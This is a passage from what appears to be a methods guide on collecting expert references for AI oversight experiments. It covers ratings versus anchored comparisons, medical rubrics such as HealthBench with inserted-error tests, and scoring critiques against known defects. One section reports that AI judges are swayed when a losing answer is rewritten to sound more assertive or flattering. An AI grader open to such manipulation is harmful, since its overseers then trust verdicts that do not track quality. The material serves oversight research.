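Suppose anchors with grades 2, 3 and 4 end up at Elo ratings of 1100, 1500 and 1900. The curve passes through all three if $aq+b=1.1\,(q-1500)/400$, to one decimal place. A painting rated 1700 then gets a grade of about 3.5. The experts may never have given it that grade. Its rating is 1700 because they often preferred it to paintings like the 1500 anchor, and often preferred paintings like the 1900 anchor to it.

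The researchers repeated the procedure with Davidson's model in place of Elo. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. So with anchors, the choice between the two models hardly matters. Their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, because both versions used the same comparisons and anchors.

### Facts are different from taste

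The advantage of comparisons tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, so it could well be smaller for factual correctness. Comparing helps an expert notice where two outputs differ. An expert could catch a hospital report that wrongly gives the missed-appointment rate as 14% by seeing a different rate in the other report, but comparing wouldn't help if both reports gave the same wrong rate.

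Translation is a closer parallel, since a translation can be plainly wrong. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators work in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and just picking the better of two. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24 respectively for English to German, and 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 for Chinese to English. Picking the better translation barely raised agreement, while marking errors side by side raised it more. For Chinese to English, side-by-side marking also turned up more major accuracy errors, many of which the translators had missed when marking one translation at a time. However, they did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so they may simply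 have improved.

Experts agree more about research reports on subjects where they can check the claims. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons, with three experts judging each, and found a kappa of 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. Ratings might well show the same pattern. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs, or 83% with half credit when just one of them called a tie. Agreement was higher when the systems differed more in quality. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suited to ranking systems but poorly suited to assessing single reports. This is a problem for oversight experiments, where researchers usually need to know whether the overseer judged a particular report correctly.

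### When ratings and comparisons disagree

People sometimes choose one option and then give the other a higher number. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of behavioural research on such reversals. Much of this research suggests that people construct their preferences on the spot from whatever stands out.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and comparisons of AI responses disagreed about 60% of the time, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the 500 human comparisons, the two methods gave the same result in 40.6% of cases and picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. In another 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, which is a less serious obstacle to combining them.

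People also disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons by the same rule gives about 63% agreement. The two checks aren't quite alike, but ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the reported disagreement between ratings and comparisons.

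Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons probably reflects the method. Bansal and colleagues think people weigh density and accuracy differently when they compare, though their examples don't all point the same way. They also used each kind of feedback to train a system that picks the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained system improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the results, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained system and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. An overseer trained on one kind of judgement might likewise score better when it is tested on the same kind.

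Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two responses and then immediately chose between them, and the strength of preference correlated 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness grades. This correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers had discarded outlying judgements and the tasks with the widest disagreement. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal grades, so comparisons can pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show.

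### Comparison can magnify tone

Comparing answers has a more serious drawback with AI judges, because it makes them easier to sway with style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Across four Llama and Qwen judges, the rewritten answer beat the original winner in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge rated each answer separately.

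In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. Ratings were equal for 85% to 93% of pairs, but in direct comparisons the judges called a tie at most 7.3% of the time. Ratings may be more stable partly because a seven-point scale is coarse and can miss small effects of tone as well as small differences in quality. Coarseness doesn't fully explain the result, though. When one answer broke an instruction and also sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate at finding the better answer, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before.

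These judges are old, and the problem may have shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found only a tiny preference for length in 21 judges, though it used a single prompt and a single measure. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other judges favoured padded answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Near-ties are also still a problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. It took an average of 11 repetitions for the majority to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability.

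None of this contradicts the painting experiment, because Zhao and colleagues measured whether experts agreed, while Tripathi and colleagues measured whether irrelevant features swayed the judge. Five experts who all like confident prose will agree more when they compare outputs than when they rate them, but they will all make the same mistake.

### A procedure for collecting both

Ratings alone are enough if the outputs differ clearly in quality or expert time is short, and they are the better choice when outputs come from different tasks. Comparisons alone are enough to rank outputs or systems on the same task. If overseers will give grades and many outputs are close in quality, both are worth collecting.

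1. Show the experts an example of each grade, taken from outside the test set. Then have each expert rate all the outputs alone, in a random order.
2. Wait a couple of days before starting the comparisons. Spend most of them on outputs with equal or neighbouring grades, and add enough distant pairs to connect the whole set. Where facts matter, ask for the errors in each output as well as the winner.
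3. Randomise which output comes first, separately for each expert, and repeat some pairs later with the order swapped. Repeats give a ceiling on the agreement one can expect: the painting experts matched their own earlier choice 78% to 93% of the time. With AI graders, run every pair in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends treating a verdict that flips as a tie or passing the pair to a person.
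4. Choose as anchors the outputs whose grades the experts agreed on most, at three or more levels. Keep a few back when fitting the curve, and check that it gives them roughly the right grades. Each type of task needs its own anchors unless experts have compared outputs across types.

When experts should see a reference answer depends on the question. For figures, citations and anything else with a settled answer, they should have the data and a checked solution from the start, or they may miss a plausible wrong number. For open questions, such as which method to use, an expert who has just read one good answer may mark down a different one, so it is safer to have the expert grade first, then read the reference and record any change to the grade.

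### What the overseer can be asked

The expert reference also limits which verdicts the experimenter can check. The ten-output example has 45 pairs of reports, and the experts graded the two reports differently in 39 of them. Overseer A puts 35 of these pairs in the experts' order, ties the other four and reverses none. Overseer B also gets 35 right but reverses four. If the experts had supplied only a ranking, A would look at least as good as B, by a margin that depends on how ties are scored. But the experimenter could not tell that A's grades are 0.8 points too high on average, because lowering all of them by a point would not change their order.

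An overseer who only accepts or rejects reports is even harder to check against a ranking. We can use the ranking to catch an overseer who rejects one report while accepting a worse one, but not to tell whether their standard is too high or too low, so we would find no mistakes by an overseer who rejects every report.

With expert grades, the experimenter can check an overseer's grades directly and can also check an overseer who only compares, except on the six pairs that the experts graded equally. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that experts might have a real preference in some of those pairs, so a few direct comparisons would be useful there. With anchored comparisons, the experimenter can check both order and level, but the check on level depends on a handful of anchors. If the experts graded those anchors a point too high, an overseer as generous as A would look accurate.

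## Writing rubrics and finding what they miss

A grade or a comparison shows how good an expert thinks a report is, but not what the expert noticed. With a rubric, the expert answers many small questions instead of one hard one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the forms a rubric can take. Holistic rubrics ask for one overall judgement, analytic rubrics grade qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, and atomic rubrics ask only whether an output meets each item on a list of small requirements. Much of the evidence on atomic rubrics comes from medicine, where answers are long and one wrong number can matter a lot.

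### Six criteria for the hospital report

The hospital report on text-message reminders used a sound method, but it gave one wrong figure and claimed too much in its conclusion. Suppose it also stated how uncertain its estimate was and recommended a trial in the hospital's own clinics. An expert might score it like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compares clinics that sent reminders with similar clinics that did not | 8 | yes | 8 |
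| 2. Gives the missed-appointment rate as 17% | 5 | no | 0 |
| 3. Says that the results may not hold outside the clinics studied | 4 | no | 0 |
| 4. States how uncertain the estimated effect is | 5 | yes | 5 |
| 5. Recommends a next step that the hospital could take | 3 | yes | 3 |
| 6. Claims that reminders will work nationwide | −5 | yes | −5 |

Criterion 6 has negative points because it describes something a good report should not contain. If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the report meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is the points earned divided by the most that any report could earn:

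$$S=\frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}=\frac{8+5+3-5}{8+5+4+5+3}=\frac{11}{25}=0.44$$

A report that met only criterion 6 would score −0.2.

This rubric has at least two faults. Criteria 3 and 6 both concern the conclusion, so the report loses 9 points for one flaw. Without criterion 3 the score would be 11/21, or 0.52. Criterion 1 is too narrow, since a report that used a randomised trial, an even better method, would not get its 8 points. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, describes German examination rules that address similar problems. Examiners may not mark a defensible solution wrong because it differs from the model answer. They also may not deduct points again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders can follow either rule.

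The expert could broaden criterion 1 to "uses a method that can separate the effect of reminders from other changes". But the grader would then have to know which methods can do that, and different graders may disagree. Nagl concludes that writing a rubric for the particular task improves agreement between model and human graders more than anything else, so it is usually better to name the acceptable methods than to leave the criterion vague. Someone also has to decide how many points each criterion is worth, based largely on how much harm each error could do.

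### HealthBench and later rubric sets

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) showed that this could work on a large scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for an AI to answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how 262 physicians from 60 countries produced the conversations and their rubrics. A conversation has about 11 criteria on average, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Physicians wrote about 86% of the criteria specifically for individual conversations. The rest come from a shared set of 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to a conversation when at least two in three clinicians consider them relevant. GPT-4.1 judges each criterion separately, and the formula above gives the score.

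Later rubric sets differ in who writes the criteria and how many there are. HealthBench Professional (2026) has 525 tasks from clinicians' own work but only about two criteria per task. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses AI to generate the criteria and draws its cases from new online consultations to keep them out of models' training data. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, applies up to 30 criteria to each answer.

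A rubric can also stop being valid when it is used in another country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with 1,022 criteria, for Japan. Emergency numbers and treatment guidelines had to change, and sometimes the logic of a criterion did too. In a case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have made the criterion penalise a true statement about the Japanese product. An AI drafted the changes and physicians checked them. Specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, so adapting a good rubric may take much less work than writing a new one.

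### Scoring the overseer by criterion or by total

An experimenter can use a rubric to score an overseer either by counting the criteria on which the overseer agrees with the experts or by comparing the overseer's total score with the experts' total. Suppose Nadia and Ben both fill in the hospital rubric. Nadia misses the wrong figure, so she marks criterion 2 as met, and she overlooks the statement of uncertainty, so she marks criterion 4 as not met. Ben disagrees with the experts only on criterion 1, which he marks as not met.

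| | Experts | Nadia | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria that match the experts | – | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points earned | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Total score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Nadia has the better total and Ben the better agreement. If $\hat m_i$ is the overseer's judgement on criterion $i$, the error in the total is

$$\hat S-S=\frac{\sum_i p_i(\hat m_i-m_i)}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

For Nadia this is $(5-5)/25=0$, because she wrongly gave 5 points and wrongly withheld 5. For Ben it is $-8/25=-0.32$. Nadia's mistakes cancelled out here but might add up on another report, so agreement on the criteria probably predicts better how she will do next time. Comparing totals still makes sense if people will use only the total, for example to check reports against a pass mark.

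Errors can also cancel out across a whole benchmark. Hisada and colleagues graded answers from 18 models with both their adapted rubrics and plain machine translations of the originals. The average score changed by only 0.027, and the models stayed in roughly the same order. But among criteria whose wording differed between the versions, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the researchers simply repeated the grading. Someone who looked only at the average scores and model order would have concluded that the translations were nearly as good as the adapted rubrics.

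Splitting a judgement into criteria doesn't always make the total score more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared five ways of using models to grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Model grades were closest to expert grades when the model was given the whole rubric and asked for one grade. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. Separate criteria are therefore useful mainly because they show where an overseer went wrong.

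Giving overseers the experts' rubric can reveal the mistakes they are supposed to find. An overseer who reads "gives the missed-appointment rate as 17%" already knows the correct rate. Overseers should instead be asked whether the rate is correct, with the answer included only in the experts' copy.

### Macro-F1 and the physicians' own disagreements

Macro-F1, which the debate experiments used for right and wrong answers, works equally well for criteria. For each class $c$ (met or not met), $TP_c$ counts the criteria that the overseer correctly put in the class, $FP_c$ those wrongly put there, and $FN_c$ those wrongly left out:

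$$F1_c=\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c},\qquad \text{macro-F1}=\tfrac12\left(F1_{\text{met}}+F1_{\text{not met}}\right)$$

Suppose a set of reports meets 80 of 100 criteria. An overseer who marks all 100 as met is right 80% of the time, but has F1 scores of 0.89 for met and 0 for not met, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.44. Another overseer spots 12 of the 20 unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 12 of the 80 met ones. This overseer is also right 80% of the time, but has F1 scores of 0.87 for met and 0.55 for not met, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.71.

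Even physicians get modest scores on this measure. HealthBench includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often (30%) on whether an answer sought the context it needed. Hisada and colleagues found a similar rate in Japan, where two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria.

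*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested a model grader on the HealthBench cases. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, had a macro-F1 of 0.698 against the physicians' labels, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against one another. The model doesn't necessarily judge better than a physician, because a grader can score higher by giving the majority view more consistently. If three-quarters of physicians would call a criterion met, two physicians chosen at random agree 62.5% of the time, but a grader that always marks it as met agrees with a random physician 75% of the time.

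Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had the same grader, Gemma, score gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model for which OpenAI had published scores graded by GPT-4.1. Gemma's score was 6.9 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria alone. So Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for particular conversations and stricter on the general ones. Subtracting a constant from its scores would therefore not make them comparable. The check against physicians covered only the general criteria, so it could not have revealed the leniency. An experimenter should use one grader for all overseers and check it on the kinds of criteria that contribute most to the total.

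Other validation results look better, though they are hard to compare. *ClinConsensus* reports a macro-F1 of about 0.83 for its own model grader. More specific criteria might explain some of the difference. Farrow and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 88% of the HealthBench criteria written for individual conversations but only 71% of the consensus criteria.

The standard for a good enough grader also varies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared its grader with the majority vote of three senior physicians on 159 answers. The grader passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own values, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second condition is poor because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier to pass.

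### Inserting one error into an answer

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous error if no criterion covers it. Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. They copied medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and added one new error to each copy, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. The model that inserted the errors had no access to the rubric. A program checked that the rest of the answer stayed essentially the same, and another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care. GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4, depending on the benchmark, then scored the original and altered answers separately.

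To summarise the results, they used the paired AUROC, which counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{paired AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs where the original scores higher}+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means that the original always scored higher, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

| | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scored higher | 31.1% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
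| Same score | 57.7% | 76.6% | 89.2% |
| Altered answer scored higher | 11.2% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Paired AUROC | 0.599 | 0.544 | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Better graders helped a little. On a separate set of HealthBench pairs, grading with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the AUROC from 0.608 to 0.656, but over half the pairs still tied.

Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, looked at 117 pairs with the change highlighted, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They agreed less about errors such as invented evidence and excessive confidence, which may persuade a patient without changing the advice.

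The results for five of the 13 error types show that the rubrics did not simply catch the worst errors and miss the minor ones. All figures are percentages for HealthBench:

| Type of error | Reviews saying it could change care | No specific criterion about the altered content | Original scored higher | Caught by a criterion added for this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to send a patient to urgent care | 100 | 24 | 73 | 44 |
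| Wrong treatment | 94 | 45 | 61 | 62 |
| Wrong dose | 100 | 72 | 20 | 31 |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood-pressure target | 100 | 88 | 16 | 17 |
| Invented evidence | 50 | 95 | 19 | 91 |

The physicians writing a rubric can foresee that an answer ought to mention emergency care, but not which of its numbers will be wrong. Across all error types, 66% of the altered answers had no conversation-specific criterion that dealt with the altered content.

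Making rubrics longer did not solve this. HealthBench rubrics with 16 or more criteria produced fewer ties than those with six or fewer, but their AUROC was about the same (0.60 against 0.57). When the scores in a pair differed, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest. Extra criteria unrelated to the error mostly give the grader more chances to make random mistakes.

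Criteria that state relevant facts help. In a smaller study, Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of correct and false answers with rubrics written by models that had information about the right answer. Removing the fact-checking criteria lowered the AUROC on the hardest pairs from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

The exact tie rates may not apply to errors that models make naturally. Nobody checked the original answers for errors, so some of the "better" versions may also have had serious problems. But this would not explain why wrong doses went unnoticed so much more often than missed emergencies.

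### What extra checks recovered

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first wrote a criterion for each of the 13 error types, worth −7 points, and had GPT-4.1 apply all of them to every answer. The last column of the table shows how often the matching criterion caught the error. Most of the criteria flagged less than 2% of the original answers, but the one for failing to seek information flagged about 45%, which makes it useless.

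The 91% for invented evidence is misleading too. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of them as fabricated, often because it treated their dates as future dates. It also flagged 8 of 10 real studies published before 2024. The criterion apparently caught added citations in general, whether or not the studies existed. The low false-flag rate on the original answers had hidden this.

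The other remedy was to check facts online. A program split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, searched for each one and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the results supported it. The researchers ran it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. It picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and marked it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It also flagged the original wording in 55.3% of pairs. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. Still, a person would have to sort through many doubtful warnings, so the check is better for choosing what an expert should review than for deducting points automatically.

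### When the overseer finds something the rubric omits

An incomplete rubric can make a good overseer look bad. Suppose Ben rejected the comparison in the hospital report for a reason the experts had overlooked: the report counted cancelled appointments as missed only at the clinics without reminders, which makes reminders look more effective than they are. The experimenter would record Ben's rejection as his one mistake, even though he had found the most serious flaw in the report. Nadia, who missed the flaw, would match the experts' total exactly.

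The HealthBench results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If rubric scores decide which answer in a pair is better, 57.7% of pairs are ties and can't be used. In the rest, an overseer who could always tell which answer contains the inserted error would agree with the rubric in $31.1/(31.1+11.2)$ of cases, or about 74%, and would appear to be wrong in the other 26%.

Overseers should therefore have space to report problems that the rubric doesn't mention. Experts who don't know which overseer raised a problem can check whether it is real. If it is, the experimenter should add it to the rubric and rescore every overseer, including those who missed it. Gaps in the rubric also matter when its scores serve as training rewards, because unlisted errors don't lower the model's reward.

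### Testing a rubric before using it

The inserted-error test is cheap enough to run on any rubric before an oversight experiment. Farrow and colleagues spent $1,136 on model calls for three benchmarks and several repeat analyses, although the clinicians volunteered their time.

1. Choose outputs that earn a reasonable score, so that there are points left to lose. A hundred is a sensible number, because it puts the 95% interval for the share of ties at about 10 percentage points either side.
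2. List the kinds of errors that would matter to someone using the work. Have a person or model who hasn't seen the rubric insert one error into a copy of each output. Change any other sentence that would give the error away, and leave everything else alone.
3. Ask experts whether each error would change what a reader does. Analyse the errors they consider harmless separately, since a tie may be the right result for those.
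4. Score both versions with the same grader, without saying which is which. Score the originals a second time as well, to see how often the result changes by chance. When Farrow and colleagues regraded their HealthBench pairs, 13% switched between a win, a tie and a loss.
5. Count wins, ties and losses for each kind of error. For every tie, check whether any criterion covers the altered content. If none does, the rubric has a gap. If one does, the grader probably failed to apply it.
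6. Add criteria for the gaps and repeat the test with new errors. Include correct outputs with unusual but true content, such as recent studies or an unfamiliar method that works, and count how many the new criteria wrongly penalise.

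## Matching critiques to a list of known defects

An error that an experimenter inserts to test a rubric can also test an overseer. If the experimenter knows what is wrong with a report, they can count how many of the defects the overseer names in a critique and how many of the overseer's complaints are mistaken.

### From a critique to a score

1. List the defects in the output. The experimenter can insert flaws into good work, use flaws that experts found earlier, or pool the complaints of many reviewers and have experts check them.
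2. Split the critique into claims, each about one problem.
3. Match the claims to the defects, using each claim and each defect at most once. A claim has to describe the same problem to count as a match, so pointing at the right paragraph isn't enough.
4. Adjudicate the unmatched claims in the same way as problems that a rubric omits: experts check them blind, and the real defects go on the list.
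5. Count the claims ($C$), the defects on the list ($D$) and the matches ($M$), and compute

$$\text{precision}=\frac{M}{C},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{M}{D},\qquad F1=\frac{2M}{C+D}$$

Precision is the share of the overseer's claims that are right, and recall is the share of known defects that the overseer named. F1 combines the two, as it did for rubric criteria. All three count every defect equally, regardless of how much harm it does.

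Suppose experts have listed five defects in the hospital report, and an overseer called Lena makes eight claims about it:

| Lena's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The missed-appointment rate should be 17%, not 14% | Matches a listed defect |
| A few clinics in one city can't support a nationwide conclusion | Matches a listed defect |
| One comparison clinic changed its booking system halfway through | Matches a listed defect |
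| Only the clinics without reminders counted cancellations as missed appointments | Real but unlisted |
| The cost estimate leaves out the price of the messages | Real but unlisted |
| The study has no comparison clinics | False |
| The data end before the reminders began | False |
| The chart shows the wrong year | False |

Before adjudication, three of Lena's eight claims count as right, and she has found three of the five defects on the list. After adjudication, five of her claims count as right, and she has found five of the seven defects now on the list. Suppose another overseer, Tom, makes four claims, and each matches a listed defect.

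| | Lena, original list | Lena, enlarged list | Tom, original list | Tom, enlarged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/8 = 0.38 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Tom has better recall on the original list, but Lena has better recall on the enlarged one. Tom still has the better F1, though his lead shrinks from 0.43 to 0.06. Adjudicators therefore have to review every overseer's unmatched claims.

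Adjudication takes a lot of work, and some experiments skip it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 AI-written programs, documents and scripts, each with five inserted errors. Software matched the model's findings to these errors by location, shared keywords and type, and counted every unmatched finding as false. In the best condition, the model made 4.5 findings per item and 1.4 of them matched, for an average precision of 31.5%. True precision could be much higher, because AI-written work may well contain errors that nobody inserted.

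The missing adjudication also makes one of Song's results hard to interpret. When the model reviewed its work in the session that produced it, precision was 26.2% with one review and 21.0% with two. The second review may have produced more mistakes, or it may have found more real errors that were not on the list. Recall was also lower with two reviews (22.7% against 28.3%), which makes the first explanation more likely, though the difference in F1 was small enough to be due to chance.

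A pooled list has a different weakness, because it leaves out any defect that nobody noticed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into research papers and had six AI models look for them using the same reviewing software. The best model caught 71.6% and all six together caught 83.3%. As a rough measure of the problem, a list pooled from all six would still have lacked one inserted error in six. Recall measured against a pooled list will therefore usually be too high.

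Pooling critiques from people and models helps. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI reviews of conference papers with the official human reviews and found that, on average, both criticised only 23% of the paragraphs that at least one of them criticised. People wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as complaints that it lacked novelty.

### Claims that do not pair off neatly

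Suppose an overseer writes that "the results section has the wrong rate and ignores the change of booking system", and later that "the rate should be 17%". The first claim fits two defects and the second fits only one. If a program pairs the first claim with the rate defect, the second claim is left unmatched. Maximum bipartite matching avoids this by choosing the largest possible set of pairs. Here it pairs the first claim with the booking system defect and the second with the rate defect, so the overseer gets credit for both.

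When a single claim names two defects, one-to-one matching gives credit for only one, so the experimenter should split the claim before matching. An overseer who points out the same wrong rate twice will have one claim left over, and calling that claim false would be misleading. The experimenter should merge duplicates before counting, or report them separately if the reader's time matters.

Some claims match a known defect only in part. An overseer might say that the missed-appointment figures "look inconsistent" without giving the wrong number, or notice only one of a defect's two parts. The experimenter can give such a claim full credit, half credit or none, but should choose the rule before seeing any critiques. Reporting whole and partial matches separately lets readers apply a different rule.

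Longer critiques tend to have higher recall because each extra claim is another chance to hit a defect. Suppose Lena adds twelve vague complaints, and one of them happens to describe a defect she had missed. Her recall on the enlarged list rises from 0.71 to 0.86, while her precision falls from 0.63 to 0.30 and her F1 from 0.67 to 0.44. An experimenter who reported only recall would conclude that the padding had improved her critique. Limiting every overseer to the same number of claims prevents this, but it also penalises someone who has found many real problems.

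### Summaries with a hidden flaw

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Some people also saw eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit. With this help, people listed about 50% more problems, but they might just have been accepting bad suggestions. The researchers used known flaws to settle this doubt.

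To check this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and describe the flaw. The writers later checked whether other people's critiques named that flaw. They also judged whether each critique was valid, so the experiment included a form of adjudication.

| | With AI critiques | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 45% | 27% |
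| Critiques judged valid | 71% | 73% |
| Average number of valid critiques | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Average number of valid critiques about other flaws | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The percentages in the first row each have a standard error of 5 points, so the gain of 18 points is unlikely to be chance. The gain on other flaws could easily be chance. People's precision hardly changed, which suggests that they had not become much less careful. They still made more invalid critiques because they made more critiques overall. The average number of invalid critiques, calculated from the table, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

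The person who planted each flaw also judged all the critiques, and might dismiss a fair complaint about the rest of the summary. An independent judge would have made the second and fourth rows more convincing.

### CriticGPT and its separate questions

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied a similar method to code in their work on CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, a step they call tampering. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also tested each bug on an AI critic and were supposed to check that the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably subtler.

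Other contractors reviewed the programs without help, taking about 50 minutes each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with some of the programming libraries. They believe better reviewers could have beaten the models.

An overall rating would not have been enough to compare these critiques. One critique might describe a serious bug and also make a false claim, while another raises two trivial points and gets both right. So graders saw four critiques of the same program at once, without knowing who had written them, and answered separate questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

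- Did the critique point out the known bug? The researchers call this critique-bug inclusion.
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one invented problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the others?

Critique-bug inclusion is recall for a single defect. The question about invented problems gets the same answer whether a critique contains one invented bug or five, so it doesn't quite measure precision. To measure precision, an experimenter has to count the claims.

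Graders agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when the program had an inserted bug and they could read its description. They often disagreed on ordinary low-rated code without a description. The two sets of programs also differed, so we can't be sure how much of the higher agreement came from the description. The description probably helped, since graders who had it didn't need to find the bug before judging the critique.

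Contractors compared AI critiques with their own descriptions of the bugs they had inserted, and they usually rated their own descriptions more highly than independent graders did. People who insert defects should therefore not grade critiques they wrote themselves.

### Catching more bugs by making more claims

McAleese and colleagues found that critics which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. To control the balance, they had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

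$$\text{predicted quality}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

A model trained on the graders' ratings predicted the quality of each critique. Raising $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, and the tested settings gave averages of two to five criticised passages per critique. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Because one critic can produce a range of results, a fair comparison between two critics has to measure how many real problems each finds at the same rate of false claims.

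In the human-AI teams, contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT, mostly kept or deleted its comments, and seldom added new ones. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though people working alone made the fewest false claims. So most of the recall came from the AI, the person improved the precision, and together they did better than CriticGPT could at any setting of $\lambda$.

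It isn't clear which balance between missed and invented bugs is best. The critiques were meant to help people rate code for training, where an invented bug might do more damage than a missed one. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train a separate model at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

### Whole and partial matches in VeriPhy

*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum bipartite matching to score a system that checks AI-generated videos against their prompts. In one clip, a hand was supposed to miss a ping-pong ball but caught it. Human annotators recorded 304 flaws in 149 clips. An AI judge then decided whether each of the system's findings matched a recorded flaw wholly, partly or not at all.

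VeriPhy found 228 flaws, or 75.0%. This counts 37 partial matches in full; giving them half credit would lower the score to 68.9%, and giving them none would lower it to 62.8%. A rival method, which uses one question to check each requirement in the prompt, found 53.9% with full credit for partial matches and 41.1% with no credit. The rule for partial matches therefore changes both scores substantially but not which method scores higher.

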